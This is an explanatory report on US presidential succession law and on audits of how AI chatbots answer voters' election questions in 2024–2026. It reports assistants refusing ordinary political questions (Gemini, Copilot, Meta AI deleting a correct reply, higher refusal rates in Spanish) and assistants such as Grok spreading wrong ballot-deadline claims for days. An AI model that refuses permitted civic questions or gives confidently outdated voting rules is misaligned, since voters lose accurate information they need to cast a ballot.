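The earlier date seems the better reading, since the drafters addressed this point and nothing in the text contradicts them. Jones would probably become president even under the later date. If Congress counted Smith's votes, Smith would become president-elect after death, and Section 3 would still make Jones president on 20 January. The main risk is that both chambers might reject Smith's votes. Nobody would then have a majority, and the House, with one vote for each state's delegation, would choose from the candidates who had received electoral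 votes, of whom the candidate who lost in November might be the only one still alive.

Section 4 of the Twentieth Amendment lets Congress pass a law covering the death of a candidate when the House or Senate has to choose the winner. Kalt found that Congress has never passed such a law. He warns that a death at that stage could eliminate a party from the contest, which would give an assassin a motive.

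An assistant should say that Jones would most likely become president, but that lawyers disagree about whether the Twentieth Amendment guarantees this if the death came before Congress counted the electoral votes. Answering "the vice president-elect takes over" would be too definite, and answering "nobody knows" would leave out strong evidence.

### From the count to noon on 20 January

The answer is settled after the count. If Smith dies, Jones becomes president at noon on 20 January and then nominates a new vice president, whom both chambers of Congress must confirm. If Jones dies instead, Smith takes office and nominates a replacement in the same way.

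The law is less clear if the president-elect falls ill or resigns. Under Section 3, the vice president-elect *acts* as president if the president-elect has "failed to qualify". Kalt explains in his Heritage essay that the House chose this phrase to cover any case in which nobody could take the oath, including disability, disqualification and an unresolved election. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious and writes only that the phrase could arguably cover disability or resignation.

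People also mix up the president-elect with the sitting president, who remains in office until noon on 20 January. If a departing president dies on 10 January, the departing vice president becomes president for ten days, and the winners of the election still take over on the 20th. If a president who has just won re-election dies in December, the vice president immediately becomes president for the rest of the old term, and the rules above determine who begins the new one.

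### Becoming president and acting as president

After the inauguration, the Twenty-Fifth Amendment applies. If the president dies, resigns or is removed, the vice president "shall become President".

The original Constitution was unclear about whether the vice president would take over the office or only its powers after a president's death. When William Henry Harrison died in 1841, Vice President John Tyler took the presidential oath and insisted that he was president. Congress accepted his claim, and the Twenty-Fifth Amendment made his view law in 1967.

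An acting president uses the powers of the office without holding it. *Constitutional Vices* (Amar and Amar, 2002) recounts how Dick Cheney did so for a couple of hours in June 2002 while George W. Bush was under anaesthesia. When Bush recovered, Cheney returned to his duties as vice president.

Anyone below the vice president in the line of succession can only act as president. The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 applies when no president or vice president is able to serve. The U.S. Code's *Vacancy in offices of both President and Vice President* (2024) reproduces the act with later amendments. The Speaker of the House is next in line, followed by the president pro tempore of the Senate, who by custom is the majority party's longest-serving senator. Either must resign from Congress before acting as president. The cabinet secretaries follow, roughly in the order Congress created their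 departments, starting with the secretary of state. A secretary must have Senate confirmation and not be under impeachment, and everyone in the line must be eligible for the presidency.

The Speaker would normally act as president until the end of the four-year term. If a cabinet secretary is acting as president, a Speaker or president pro tempore who later becomes available can take over, which critics call "bumping". If the president or vice president was only temporarily unable to serve, the acting president leaves when either recovers. An assistant should therefore avoid writing that the Speaker "becomes president".

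The Act also covers Inauguration Day, when the cabinet part of the line can be almost empty. Neale reports that in 2017 no cabinet member in the line was in office from noon until James Mattis became defence secretary later that day. The president pro tempore, Orrin Hatch, stayed away from the ceremony as a precaution. Kalt (2024) argues in *A Distinct System for Presidential Succession on Inauguration Day* that Congress should write separate rules for that day, as the Twentieth Amendment allows.

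### Can members of Congress be in the line?

The Constitution lets Congress decide "what Officer shall then act as President" when the presidency and vice presidency are both vacant, and Congress has changed its choice twice. A 1792 law put the president pro tempore first and the Speaker second, but only until a special election. In 1886 Congress switched to cabinet secretaries, partly because both congressional posts had been vacant while President James Garfield lay dying in 1881. Harry Truman, who inherited the presidency in 1945, objected that this let him pick his own successor by appointing a secretary of state. In 1947 Congress put elected leaders first in line again but left out the special election that Truman wanted.

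Amar and Amar (1995), in *Is the Presidential Succession Law Constitutional?*, argue that legislators cannot constitutionally be in the line of succession. The Constitution forbids members of Congress to hold "any Office under the United States", so they conclude that a legislator is not an "Officer" in the sense of the succession clause. An earlier draft of that clause referred to an officer "of the United States", but a style committee removed the last four words, apparently without meaning to change the sense. James Madison, who had been at the convention, thought the 1792 law was a mistake for this reason. Amar and Amar admit that their textual argument is "not quite a slam dunk", because the Constitution also requires the House to choose "their Speaker and other Officers".

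They put more weight on conflicts of interest. Congress can remove a president by impeachment, and its leaders should not gain the presidency by doing so. In 1868 Senator Benjamin Wade, who was next in line, voted to convict President Andrew Johnson and had apparently already chosen his own cabinet. The brothers also point out that a Speaker cannot serve in the House and act as president at the same time, so the Speaker has to resign. But if only an officer may act as president, as Madison believed, resigning ends the Speaker's claim.

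Defenders of the law base one reply on the wording of the succession clause. Neale quotes the law professor Howard Wasserman, who told the Senate in 2003 that the clause may use "Officer" alone because it is broader than "Officer of the United States". If so, the word could include officers of the House and Senate. Defenders also point out that the Congress of 1792 included several framers of the Constitution and that George Washington signed the law it passed.

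That history is weaker support than it seems. According to Neale, the House voted to remove the congressional leaders from the 1792 bill, and the Senate insisted on restoring them. Members who had attended the convention disagreed with one another. The Senate's majority may also have wanted to keep Thomas Jefferson, the secretary of state and a political opponent, out of the line. Goldstein (2022) gives a less partisan reason. The convention had named the president of the Senate as the successor before it created the vice presidency.

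Long practice is a better argument. *Trump v. Anderson, Professor Akhil Reed Amar*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy by a writer who once agreed with the Amar brothers, counts a total of 171 years in which congressional leaders have been in the line of succession. The writer also argues that the presidency is not an "Office under the United States", so the Constitution would not require a Speaker to resign before acting as president. But the 1947 Act requires resignation anyway, so this argument does not solve the problem.

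The Amars' case against the law is serious, particularly on conflicts of interest, but Congress has not been persuaded to change the law and no court has struck it down. Under current law, the Speaker is next in line after the vice president. An assistant should say so plainly, and mention the dispute if the user asks whether the law is constitutional or what could go wrong. The dispute could matter a great deal in a crisis. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Yes, the Presidential Succession Act is Constitutional*, which defends the law, warns that if the Amars are right, several people could claim the presidency at once.

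### The office and the person who holds it

The law sets the line of succession by office, so the people in it change when the officeholders do. USAGov's *Order of presidential succession*, the federal government's public guide, lists 18 offices and no names. Users often want a name, and the right one can change quickly in the weeks around a new Congress.

The terms of the current House and its Speaker end at noon on 3 January 2027. Until then, the Speaker remains next in line after the vice president, whatever happened in the November midterms. Amar and Amar point out that this is true even of a Speaker who has just lost their own seat. After that, under the Succession Act, the president pro tempore is next in line until the new House elects a Speaker.

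That gap is usually short, but in January 2023 the House took until the fifth day to elect a Speaker. 3 January 2027 is a Sunday, and Congress can pass a law to meet on a later day. House members' terms would still end that Sunday, so meeting later would lengthen the gap.

If both top offices became vacant during the gap, the president pro tempore could end up acting as president for two years. Neale writes that a newly elected Speaker could take over, but the Act's wording suggests otherwise. The U.S. Code provides for this kind of replacement only in the part about cabinet secretaries, while a president pro tempore who fills a vacancy caused by death continues "until the expiration of the then current Presidential term". On that reading, a senator who took over on the afternoon of 3 January 2027 would stay until January 2029, even if the House elected a Speaker that evening.

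If a user asks in December 2026 who is next in the line of succession after the vice president, an assistant should answer "the Speaker of the House", give the current Speaker's name after checking it, and add that the new House will elect a Speaker in January.

### When the user gives no date

If a user asks about the sitting president, the assistant can assume they mean today and answer "the vice president". If a user asks about the president-elect between the election and the inauguration, the assistant should also answer as of today and state the date, because the answer may be different a week later.

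In December 2026 there is no president-elect, so today's date does not help. The assistant could ask, "Do you mean before the electors vote in December, or after?" But the full answer is short enough to give straight away, with the assumption stated first and the question left for the end:

> I'm assuming you mean the winner of the 2028 presidential election. If that person died before the electors vote on 19 December 2028, the party could name a replacement, but the electors would decide, and they might not choose the running mate. If the winner died after that vote, the running mate would most likely become president on 20 January 2029. Lawyers disagree about whether the Constitution guarantees this before Congress counts the votes, normally on 6 January, but it certainly does afterward. If the death came after the inauguration, the vice president would take over immediately.

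## Why do correct answers go out of date?

On 21 July 2024 President Joe Biden withdrew from that year's election. Within hours, people were sharing an answer from Grok, the assistant on Elon Musk's social network X. Grok had written that "the ballot deadline has passed for several states for the 2024 election" and listed Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. This implied that the Democrats were too late to replace Biden on the ballot in those states.

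Grok was wrong about all nine states. The Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) and counterparts from Michigan, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington wrote to Musk on 5 August that each state had an upcoming deadline that still allowed changes to the presidential ticket. The Democrats had not formally nominated anyone when Biden withdrew, so the states were still waiting for the party's choice.

Only paying subscribers could use Grok, and its answers came with a disclaimer that users should verify them. Neither precaution helped much, because users copied the answer into posts on several platforms, where the secretaries said it reached millions of people. Grok kept giving the same answer until 31 July, ten days after the withdrawal.

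The secretaries asked X to do what ChatGPT already did and send users with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by the national association of secretaries of state. Axios' *Musk's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, secretaries of state say* (2024) reports that Steve Simon of Minnesota called X's response to the problem a "shoulder shrug". Later that month, X added a notice at the start of Grok's election answers directing users to Vote.gov, a federal site, and the secretaries welcomed the change, according to Fernando's *Elon Musk’s X changes Grok chatbot* (2024). The notice gives users a reliable place to check, but a wrong answer can still appear beneath it.

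Grok's answer had never been correct, so it did not go out of date. Other assistants gave answers that had been correct until that afternoon. In tests that the NZ Herald (2024) describes, ChatGPT answered that Biden was still running just after he announced his withdrawal, but gave the right answer an hour later. Perplexity also listed him as a candidate that day. Microsoft's Copilot correctly answered direct questions about the withdrawal almost at once, but refused to answer when testers asked who was running for president. Google's Gemini refused to answer political questions and linked to Google search. Meta AI correctly named JD Vance as Trump's running mate, then replaced its answer with a link to voting information.

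Refusing to answer prevents outdated answers, but it also withholds correct ones, as Meta AI's deleted reply shows. An hour's delay does little harm to most voters, who could get the news elsewhere. Grok's error was more serious because it lasted ten days and concerned rules that few people could check against the news.

### Three state rules that assistants missed

Most outdated answers get no such attention, because they concern small procedural rules. In June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit research group, asked six assistants voters' questions about ten states, in English and Spanish, with web search available. The table shows three rules that the assistants got wrong especially often, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). For each rule, at least seven of the twelve answers were outdated or inaccurate.

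| State | What assistants often wrote | Rule in June 2026 | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | A county can reject a mail ballot only because the date on the outer envelope is missing or wrong | A date error alone does not disqualify the ballot | A federal court ruling in 2025 |
| Arizona | Voters have five business days after Election Day to fix a signature that does not match | Five calendar days | A temporary law for the 2024–2026 election cycles |
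| Minnesota | The witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any US citizen aged 18 or over can be the witness | A 2024 state law |

Minnesota's is the simplest case. Years of forms, guides and news stories repeat the old requirement, and relatively few pages describe the new one. This is probably a better explanation for the errors than the knowledge cutoff, because the legislature had changed the rule two years before the test. Following the old answer would not invalidate anyone's ballot, but it could stop someone from voting. For example, a student whose only available witness is a roommate registered in Wisconsin might give up.

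The error about Arizona can make a voter lose their ballot. For the election of 3 November 2026, five calendar days ended on Sunday 8 November and five business days on Tuesday 10 November. A voter who trusted the old answer of five business days and contacted the county on Monday was too late. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash avoided this mistake. De la Fuente and colleagues think the other assistants shared a problem with their sources, because accuracy on Arizona questions varied little between models. If current information had been easy to find, the better models should have done better than the rest, as they did on Ohio and North Carolina.

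The change was also easy to miss because Arizona's lawmakers overrode the business-day deadline for a few years rather than abolishing it. An assistant could still find the older provision and quote real legal text. Unless lawmakers act again, the business-day rule should return after the 2026 cycle, and the answer that the Institute marked as outdated would then be correct again.

Early in 2026, Arizona also moved its primary from 4 August to 21 July, but Meta's assistant, Muse Spark, still gave the August date. Anyone who relied on that answer would have missed the election by two weeks.

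### How long will the Pennsylvania answer last?

Pennsylvania's rule on dating mail ballots has changed so often that even a careful person could get it wrong. Under Act 77, the 2019 law that opened mail voting to everyone in the state, voters are supposed to sign and date the return envelope. Votebeat (2025) reports that election officials do not use that date to decide whether a ballot arrived on time, but some counties rejected thousands of ballots without a correct one. In 2025 a federal trial judge held that these rejections violate the US Constitution, and on 26 August the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, unanimously agreed. The court concluded that "discarding thousands of ballots every election is not a reasonable trade-off" for the date's very limited value in detecting fraud.

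The ruling did not remove the date line. *Sign, Date, and Return*, Pennsylvania's set of official notices for the May 2026 primary, still includes the instruction to date the envelope. That is sound advice, since a dated envelope is safe whatever the courts do next. But an assistant can easily add "or the county will reject your ballot", especially when older pages make that connection. In one such guide, the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn warned readers that missing dates were the most common reason for discarded ballots in a recent primary.

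Earlier court victories for voters had also been short-lived. By October 2025 courts had issued at least nine rulings that changed the rule, according to NewtownPANow (2025). In September 2022, for example, the state told counties to include undated ballots. Two weeks later the US Supreme Court vacated the decision behind that guidance, as Democracy Docket's *After U.S. Supreme Court Order, Pennsylvania Clarifies Mail-in Ballot Guidance* recounts. In November 2024 officials in Bucks County voted to count 405 ballots with date problems, and the state's highest court overruled them. Much of a model's training text therefore describes either the old rule or a court order that another court soon reversed.

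The wording of the question seems to have mattered too. The Institute asked directly what happens if a Pennsylvania voter forgets the date, and that question was not among the four with the most errors. Models made more errors when asked whether the county will notify a voter about a mistake on a mail ballot. De la Fuente and colleagues noticed the same pattern elsewhere, with models more often right when a prompt named the specific requirement than when the requirement was part of a broader question. A search about ballot mistakes in general probably brings up older lists of fatal errors, many of which include a missing date.

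The Republican National Committee asked the US Supreme Court in February 2026 to overturn the Third Circuit's decision. The docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Republican National Committee, et al., Petitioners v. Bette Eakin, et al* (2026) shows that the justices were due to consider the request on 25 June, after the Institute had collected its answers. They then invited the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Court, to give an opinion. The invitation does not suspend the Third Circuit's ruling, but Democracy Docket's *Supreme Court signals it will hear high-stakes case on Pennsylvania mail ballots* treats it as a strong sign that the Court will take the case. That inference is reasonable, although the site's founder heads the law firm that represents the voters.

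The answer in the Institute's key therefore appears to have remained correct until the November election. WHYY's voters' guide of 28 October, *So you made a mistake on your mail ballot* (2026), explains that Bucks County sends a postcard to voters whose ballots lack a signature or a secrecy envelope. It does not list date errors as a reason for a postcard there, which is what one would expect if the 2025 ruling was still in force.

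That could change in 2027, and both the US Supreme Court and Pennsylvania's supreme court could affect the outcome. The state court has a separate case before it under state law. If it decides that the Pennsylvania constitution protects undated ballots, counties would have to count them even if the federal ruling is overturned. If it upholds the date requirement, the federal ruling would still stop counties from rejecting undated ballots for as long as that ruling stands.

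An answer key can go out of date, just like the answers it grades. The Institute's key included upcoming changes, and de la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements apply to mid-June. At that time, a good answer about late-arriving ballots would have mentioned that *Watson v. Republican National Committee* was pending. The Court decided *Watson* on 29 June, so by July it was wrong to call the case pending. Anyone who reuses a key needs to check it again first, or they will penalise assistants for being more current than the key.

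### A week in Louisiana

*Watson* left each state's existing deadline in place. *Louisiana v. Callais*, which the Court decided two months earlier, was more disruptive. In spring 2026, the best answer to "Which congressional map will Louisiana use this year?" changed twice in less than a week.

Louisiana's map included a second district with a Black majority. The dispute was over how far a state may rely on race in drawing such districts to comply with the Voting Rights Act, the 1965 law against racial discrimination in voting. *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that the justices heard the case in one term without deciding it and ordered a second argument, held on 15 October 2025. That month Louisiana's lawmakers postponed the period for candidates to enter the race, in case an early ruling left time for a new map. No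 early ruling came, and NOTUS reported that the state had decided to keep its map for the midterms. That was the correct answer until 28 April 2026, less than three weeks before the 16 May primary.

On 29 April the Court ruled, six to three, that the map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. A voter who asked about the map that evening needed a more complicated reply, because Louisiana had no replacement and KPEL (2026), a local radio station, judged that the election calendar made a new one unlikely before November.

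Five days later that forecast was out of date too. The Supreme Court normally waits about a month before it formally sends a judgment to the lower court. On 4 May it agreed to send this one sooner, which potentially cleared the way for new districts in time for the midterms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Agrees to Fast-Track Voting Rights Act Mandate* (2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, writing that the Court's recent actions had caused "chaos" in the state. Democracy Docket's *Supreme Court clears path for Louisiana to gerrymander mid-election* (2026) reports that Black voters in the case had asked the justices to wait until after the midterms. From then on, voters needed to know what Louisiana's legislature had done, which they could not learn from a summary of the Court's opinion.

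Voters in other states needed different answers. Florida's legislature approved a new map on the day of the ruling, and Ballotpedia (2026) counted six states so far with new congressional boundaries for the midterms. Virginia's supreme court was still considering whether the state's redistricting amendment was lawful. Mississippi's governor had announced a special session to redraw the state's maps once the decision came. An assistant relying only on the holding in *Callais* could have explained what states may do, but could not have told a voter in any of these states which district they lived in.

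The Court can also reverse direction within weeks. WHYY's *'Pre-election chaos'* (2026) covers its August 2026 decision to let the administration proceed with parts of an executive order by President Trump that restricts mail voting. That decision lifted an injunction that Pennsylvania and nearly two dozen other states had won. *Supreme Court blocks Trump mail ballot order for 2026 election* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that the Court blocked the order for that election on 14 September, when midterm voting was already under way. An assistant that found the August article in October and stopped searching would have given voters the wrong rule, even though the article was accurate when it appeared.

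### Why the old rule survives

The most obvious errors come from the knowledge cutoff. In the Institute's test, DeepSeek V4 Pro treated the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 answers and gave 2024 dates 15 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 2024 dates nine times. Ordinary users may see somewhat fewer of these errors, because the Institute reached both models through the programming interface, which may not supply today's date as a company's own app often does.

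Search can make up for a model's training cutoff only if the model uses it. Anthropic's models searched 92% to 95% of the time on prompts about the midterms, which covered subjects such as candidates, voting procedures and election dates. But the three published examples are all versions of one question about who is running, and all mention the midterms. The words "2026 midterm elections" strongly suggest that the answer may be recent.

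"Who can witness my absentee ballot?" contains no such hint. It sounds as if it has a permanent answer, so a model may be more likely to rely on memory. Anthropic did not publish separate rates for different subjects, so outsiders can't tell whether the prompts without a search were mostly of this kind. This is worth finding out because the Minnesota and Arizona errors concern this sort of rule.

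The Institute's results suggest that models often give incomplete answers when they don't search. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. De la Fuente and colleagues think the model had probably not searched in those cases. They did not prove this, since a model can search and fail to cite what it found, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

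Searching can also return outdated answers, because old pages stay online and new pages can repeat old facts. *Executive Branch Succession Guarantees Government Continuity* (Grimsby, 2026), published on 8 September 2026, has a table headed "Current Order (2026)" that lists Kamala Harris as vice president and Mike Johnson as Speaker of the House. The article also names Antony Blinken as secretary of state. The three held those posts together only from October 2023, when Johnson became Speaker, until January 2025, when Harris and Blinken left office.

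Preferring recent pages, a common defence against stale answers, would not catch this mistake. The article has a recent date, repeats "as of 2026", and gets the legal order broadly right. An assistant should therefore treat a page's publication date as evidence of when someone posted it, not of when its facts were last true. It could catch the mistake here by checking the names against the offices' own websites.

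When a rule has a built-in end date, its expiry is harder to notice because it comes without a court ruling or a headline. Arizona's deadline is one example, and Utah's rule on mail ballots may be another. Utah's mail ballots ask for a four-digit identification number, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without one by checking the signature instead. An answer that mentions this safeguard without the year could mislead someone who reads it before a later election.

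### Finding the rule in force

The procedure below should work for an assistant, a person checking an assistant, or a researcher building an answer key. It is written for American election law. The second and fourth steps would be shorter in a country with one national election authority.

1. **Fix the place, the election and the date.** The date that matters is when the voter will act, or did act. Someone who asks in September about a November deadline needs November's rule.
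2. **Find the text that applies on that date.** Check when it took effect and whether it expires. Look for temporary laws that override the permanent one, as in Arizona. A bill does not count until it becomes law. At the end of June 2026, PBS reported, the SAVE America Act, which would restrict mail ballots and require proof of citizenship to register, had passed the House but not the Senate.
3. **Look for court orders about that text.** Find the latest one, confirm that it binds the state in question, and check whether another court has paused or vacated it. A request for review changes nothing by itself.
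4. **Compare the result with the state election office's guidance for that election.** If they conflict, find out which is newer. Separate what the guidance asks voters to do from what happens if they don't.
5. **Check what could change before the voter acts.** This includes pending cases, expiry dates and new laws that have not yet taken effect.
6. **Put the date in the answer.** Name the most likely cause of a change, if there is one.

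Suppose a voter had asked on 1 November 2026, "I forgot to date my Pennsylvania mail ballot. Will it still count?" The statute asks for a date, so an assistant that stopped at the second step would probably have answered no. The third step leads to the Third Circuit's decision. The court had refused to rehear the case in October 2025, and through early June 2026 the Supreme Court's docket listed no order pausing the ruling. A last check for newer orders would have been necessary, because the docket could have changed since. If that check found nothing, the assistant could have replied:

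> Yes, as long as it arrives on time and has no other problem. As of 1 November 2026, Pennsylvania counties cannot reject a mail ballot just because the date on the envelope is missing or wrong. A federal appeals court decided this in August 2025. Republicans have asked the US Supreme Court to overturn that decision, so the rule could change for later elections. Your county must notify you if it plans to reject your ballot for another reason, and you can check the ballot's status on the state's tracking page.

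The same steps lead to the opposite answer for a ballot from November 2024. At that time, the state's high court had ordered counties not to count ballots with date errors. WBHM's *Pennsylvania’s high court sides with Republicans on misdated mail ballots* quotes the court's statement that the order "shall be authoritative and controlling". If a user asks why their ballot did not count that year, the correct answer is the old rule.

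## How accurate are chatbots' election answers?

In the main American audits of 2025 and 2026, the share of election answers that failed ranges from 0% to 90%. Most of that variation comes from differences in the questions auditors asked and what they counted as a failure. Three of the 2026 audits had much more similar results on practical questions, such as how to vote and which House district an address is in, than their headlines suggest. In each, 11% to 14% of those answers contained wrong or outdated information.

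Those figures are averages, and accuracy varies a lot between assistants. In one October audit, Claude was wrong on about a third of voting questions and ChatGPT on about a tenth.

### The 2024 workshop

AI Democracy Projects, led by the journalist Julia Angwin and the Princeton professor Alondra Nelson, ran a test in early 2024. Its testers, who included election officials, typed a prompt and saw replies from five models at once: GPT-4, Gemini, Claude, Llama 2 and Mistral. They voted on whether each reply was inaccurate, biased, incomplete or harmful. Half the replies were inaccurate and more than a third were incomplete or harmful, according to Fast Company's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election*. Google said in Bloomberg's *AI chatbots not ready for election prime time, study shows* (2024) that it was regularly making technical improvements to address such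 problems.

Newer models have replaced all five, so the numbers are out of date. Later audits share one of the workshop's weaknesses. Its testers used the models through the developer interface (the API), and people using the companies' own apps may have seen different answers. Proof News acknowledged this but pointed out that many voters probably use the API versions without knowing it, in apps that other businesses build.

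### States United: from 8% to no errors

States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries twice. In September and October 2025, its researchers collected 497 answers from six states to three basic questions: how to register, when the primary is and when the general election is. They checked the answers against official state election sites and marked an answer as inaccurate if any claim in it was wrong. By that standard, about 15 of Google's answers (6.9%) and about 23 of ChatGPT's (8.2%) were inaccurate.

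In January and February 2026 they collected 402 more, nearly all about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and found no factual errors. The new questions also covered mail voting, polling places, candidates and how officials count the results.

Some of the improvement is probably real, because the second list of questions was harder and a fall from 7% or 8% to 0% is unlikely to be luck. But the 0% is less impressive than it looks. On about 2 February, Google began replacing its written summaries on election topics with a bare list of links, which makes no claims about the law and so can't be wrong about it. At least 79 of the 402 responses were of this kind. The second round also left out North Carolina, Nevada and Wisconsin.

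States United did not count omissions as errors either. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and Google's written summaries did so in 44.4%. Every written answer about Arizona's race was incomplete. At least nine people had declared there, and others could still file. States United reports these figures as prominently as the 0%, but quoting the 0% alone misrepresents the study.

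The researchers may also have changed how they distinguished errors from omissions between rounds. CyberScoop, a security news site, gives faulty candidate lists and false guidance about polling places as examples of the 2025 errors, but States United says the first round asked about neither. If the researchers counted a faulty candidate list as an error in 2025 and as an omission in 2026, part of the improvement comes from that change in classification.

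### Forum AI: 36% and 90%

In May 2026 Forum AI published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok that used experts as judges and had more than 3,100 questions on politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, a newsletter post by one of those experts, puts the total at 12,500 responses.

Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers to the election questions contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

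The second rate, 90%, is the share of answers that failed on at least one of accuracy, bias and sourcing. The judges found factual errors in only 36% of answers, so most of the failures, at least 54 of every 100 answers, were on bias or sourcing alone. Poor sourcing is a real fault, but reading 90% as the share of wrong answers overstates that share by a factor of two and a half.

Even 36% is far above what other audits found for voting rules. Forum AI tested knowledge of the news, and answers about campaigns and candidates tend to be longer than answers about deadlines. When one error is enough to fail, longer answers are more likely to fail. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with five claims will contain an error about 10% of the time, and an answer with 20 claims about 33% of the time.

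### Six models in ten states

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's June 2026 test, the source of the outdated state rules in the previous section, has a more demanding design. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. Seven were the same for every state, and eight were about the state's own rules or recent changes to them. Current and former election officials advised on the wording. The researchers asked six models each question once in English and once in Spanish, producing 900 answers in each language. They also tried prompts containing false claims, and the models rejected most of those claims.

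The researchers first wrote a full answer to each question from official sources. A language model compared every response with that answer and flagged possible problems. Seven analysts then assigned the grades and independently reviewed a sample of 300 responses to check whether the grading was consistent.

In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were right on the main point but incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate.

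De la Fuente and colleagues describe the 12% as answers that could meaningfully mislead a voter, but the number could be higher under their grading rules. An answer counts as incomplete if it leaves out a required step and a voter who followed it could therefore have a ballot rejected, miss a deadline or be turned away. Applied strictly, this definition would mean that about 28% of the English answers could have led to someone losing their vote. But the researchers also write that the omissions varied in severity and that some answers left out details that were merely useful, so the true figure is probably between 12% and 28%.

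The models fell into two groups. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. The figures were 66% for Grok 4.3, 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 63% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. Each score is based on 150 answers, so the lower four have a margin of error of about eight points either way, which is too wide to rank them reliably. The gap between them and the top two is too large to be chance. Meta's score calls for extra caution because analysts had to type the questions into its chatbot by hand, while a program collected the other models' answers through an API.

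### The gap between English and Spanish

Every model did worse in Spanish. Across all six, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%. GPT-5.5 dropped least, to 82%, while DeepSeek fell to 40% and Muse Spark to 38%.

About two-thirds of the decline came from answers that were right on the main point but left something out. They often omitted details a voter needs in order to act, such as a deadline, the full list of accepted identification or the option of casting a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they confirm that the voter is eligible. The rest of the decline came from outdated or inaccurate answers, which rose from 12% to 18%. Literal translation also led some answers to confuse polling places with county election offices, so a voter could have gone to the wrong building.

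One of the widest gaps between English and Spanish came on a simple question, whether a person can vote by mail in a given state. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked it in English, 77% of the answers were complete and accurate, compared with 42% in Spanish.

The models may search less when the prompt is in Spanish, which could explain part of the gap between English and Spanish answers. On the prompts with false claims, about 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish answers had no citations. This is only indirect evidence, and it comes from a different set of questions. Brevity does not explain the gap, because Spanish answers were about as long as English ones. The size of a state's Spanish-speaking population does not explain it either, since it had no strong relationship with how complete the answers were.

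A second audit found that in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). These rates cover only four questions. If both audits are right, Spanish speakers are less likely than English speakers to get an answer, and less likely to get a complete one. Neither audit tested any other language.

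### The October study that NPR reported

The Spanish refusal rates come from the largest audit, which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned from the consulting firm Dewey Square Group. The researchers took popular questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search products, AI Overviews and AI Mode. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governor.

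In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained outdated or inaccurate information. In 5.9% of all answers, the mistake could cause a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. The errors in more than half of the faulty answers were therefore probably harmless.

Across all the questions, which also covered candidates' backgrounds, policies and chances of winning, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. The categories don't match exactly, but the assistants seem to have done worse on voting rules than on candidates. Mistakes about voting rules are worse for voters, because a wrong deadline can keep them from voting.

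According to Gardner, accuracy depended more on the assistant than on the question. Claude and Copilot together accounted for 75% of the clear errors. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each of the seven services supplied the same number of answers, about 7% of the answers from the other four must have been wrong or outdated.

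McQue's NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), brought the study to a wide audience on 2 November, the day before the election. Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), gives an example from Michigan's 4th congressional district, where Claude listed registration deadlines later than the real ones. That mistake is more dangerous than listing deadlines that are too early.

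All these rates are interim. IFPG planned a final report with more than 300,000 answers, collected through Election Day. The rates come from a graded sample, not from all 151,872 answers, so the size of the full collection is a poor guide to their precision.

### The 3,000 voter guides

On the same day as NPR's story, the technology site Futurism reported on a separate study, a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides. The line under the article's headline was "A nearly 48-percent error rate", but 48% was not the study's error rate.

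*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) retells a *Washington Post* investigation from 24 October, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. For that investigation, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every US county. They were not involved in IFPG's work, and their test had a different task, a different set of places and a partly different set of chatbots, including Amazon's Alexa+.

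In 48% of its guides, the chatbot did not say which congressional district the address was in. When it did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time, so about 41 of every 100 guides named the right district and about 11 named the wrong one. Wilkins gives both percentages accurately in the body of the article, but the line under the headline counts every missing district as a mistake.

The difference matters to voters because they can look up a district that their guide leaves out, but if the guide names the wrong one, they may spend an evening comparing candidates who are not on their ballot.

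Claude and Alexa+ gave a wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district, so a ranking by correct answers might look quite different. The ranking also needs caution because each chatbot probably handled a different set of addresses. The country has a little over 3,100 counties, so 3,000-odd guides is about one per county.

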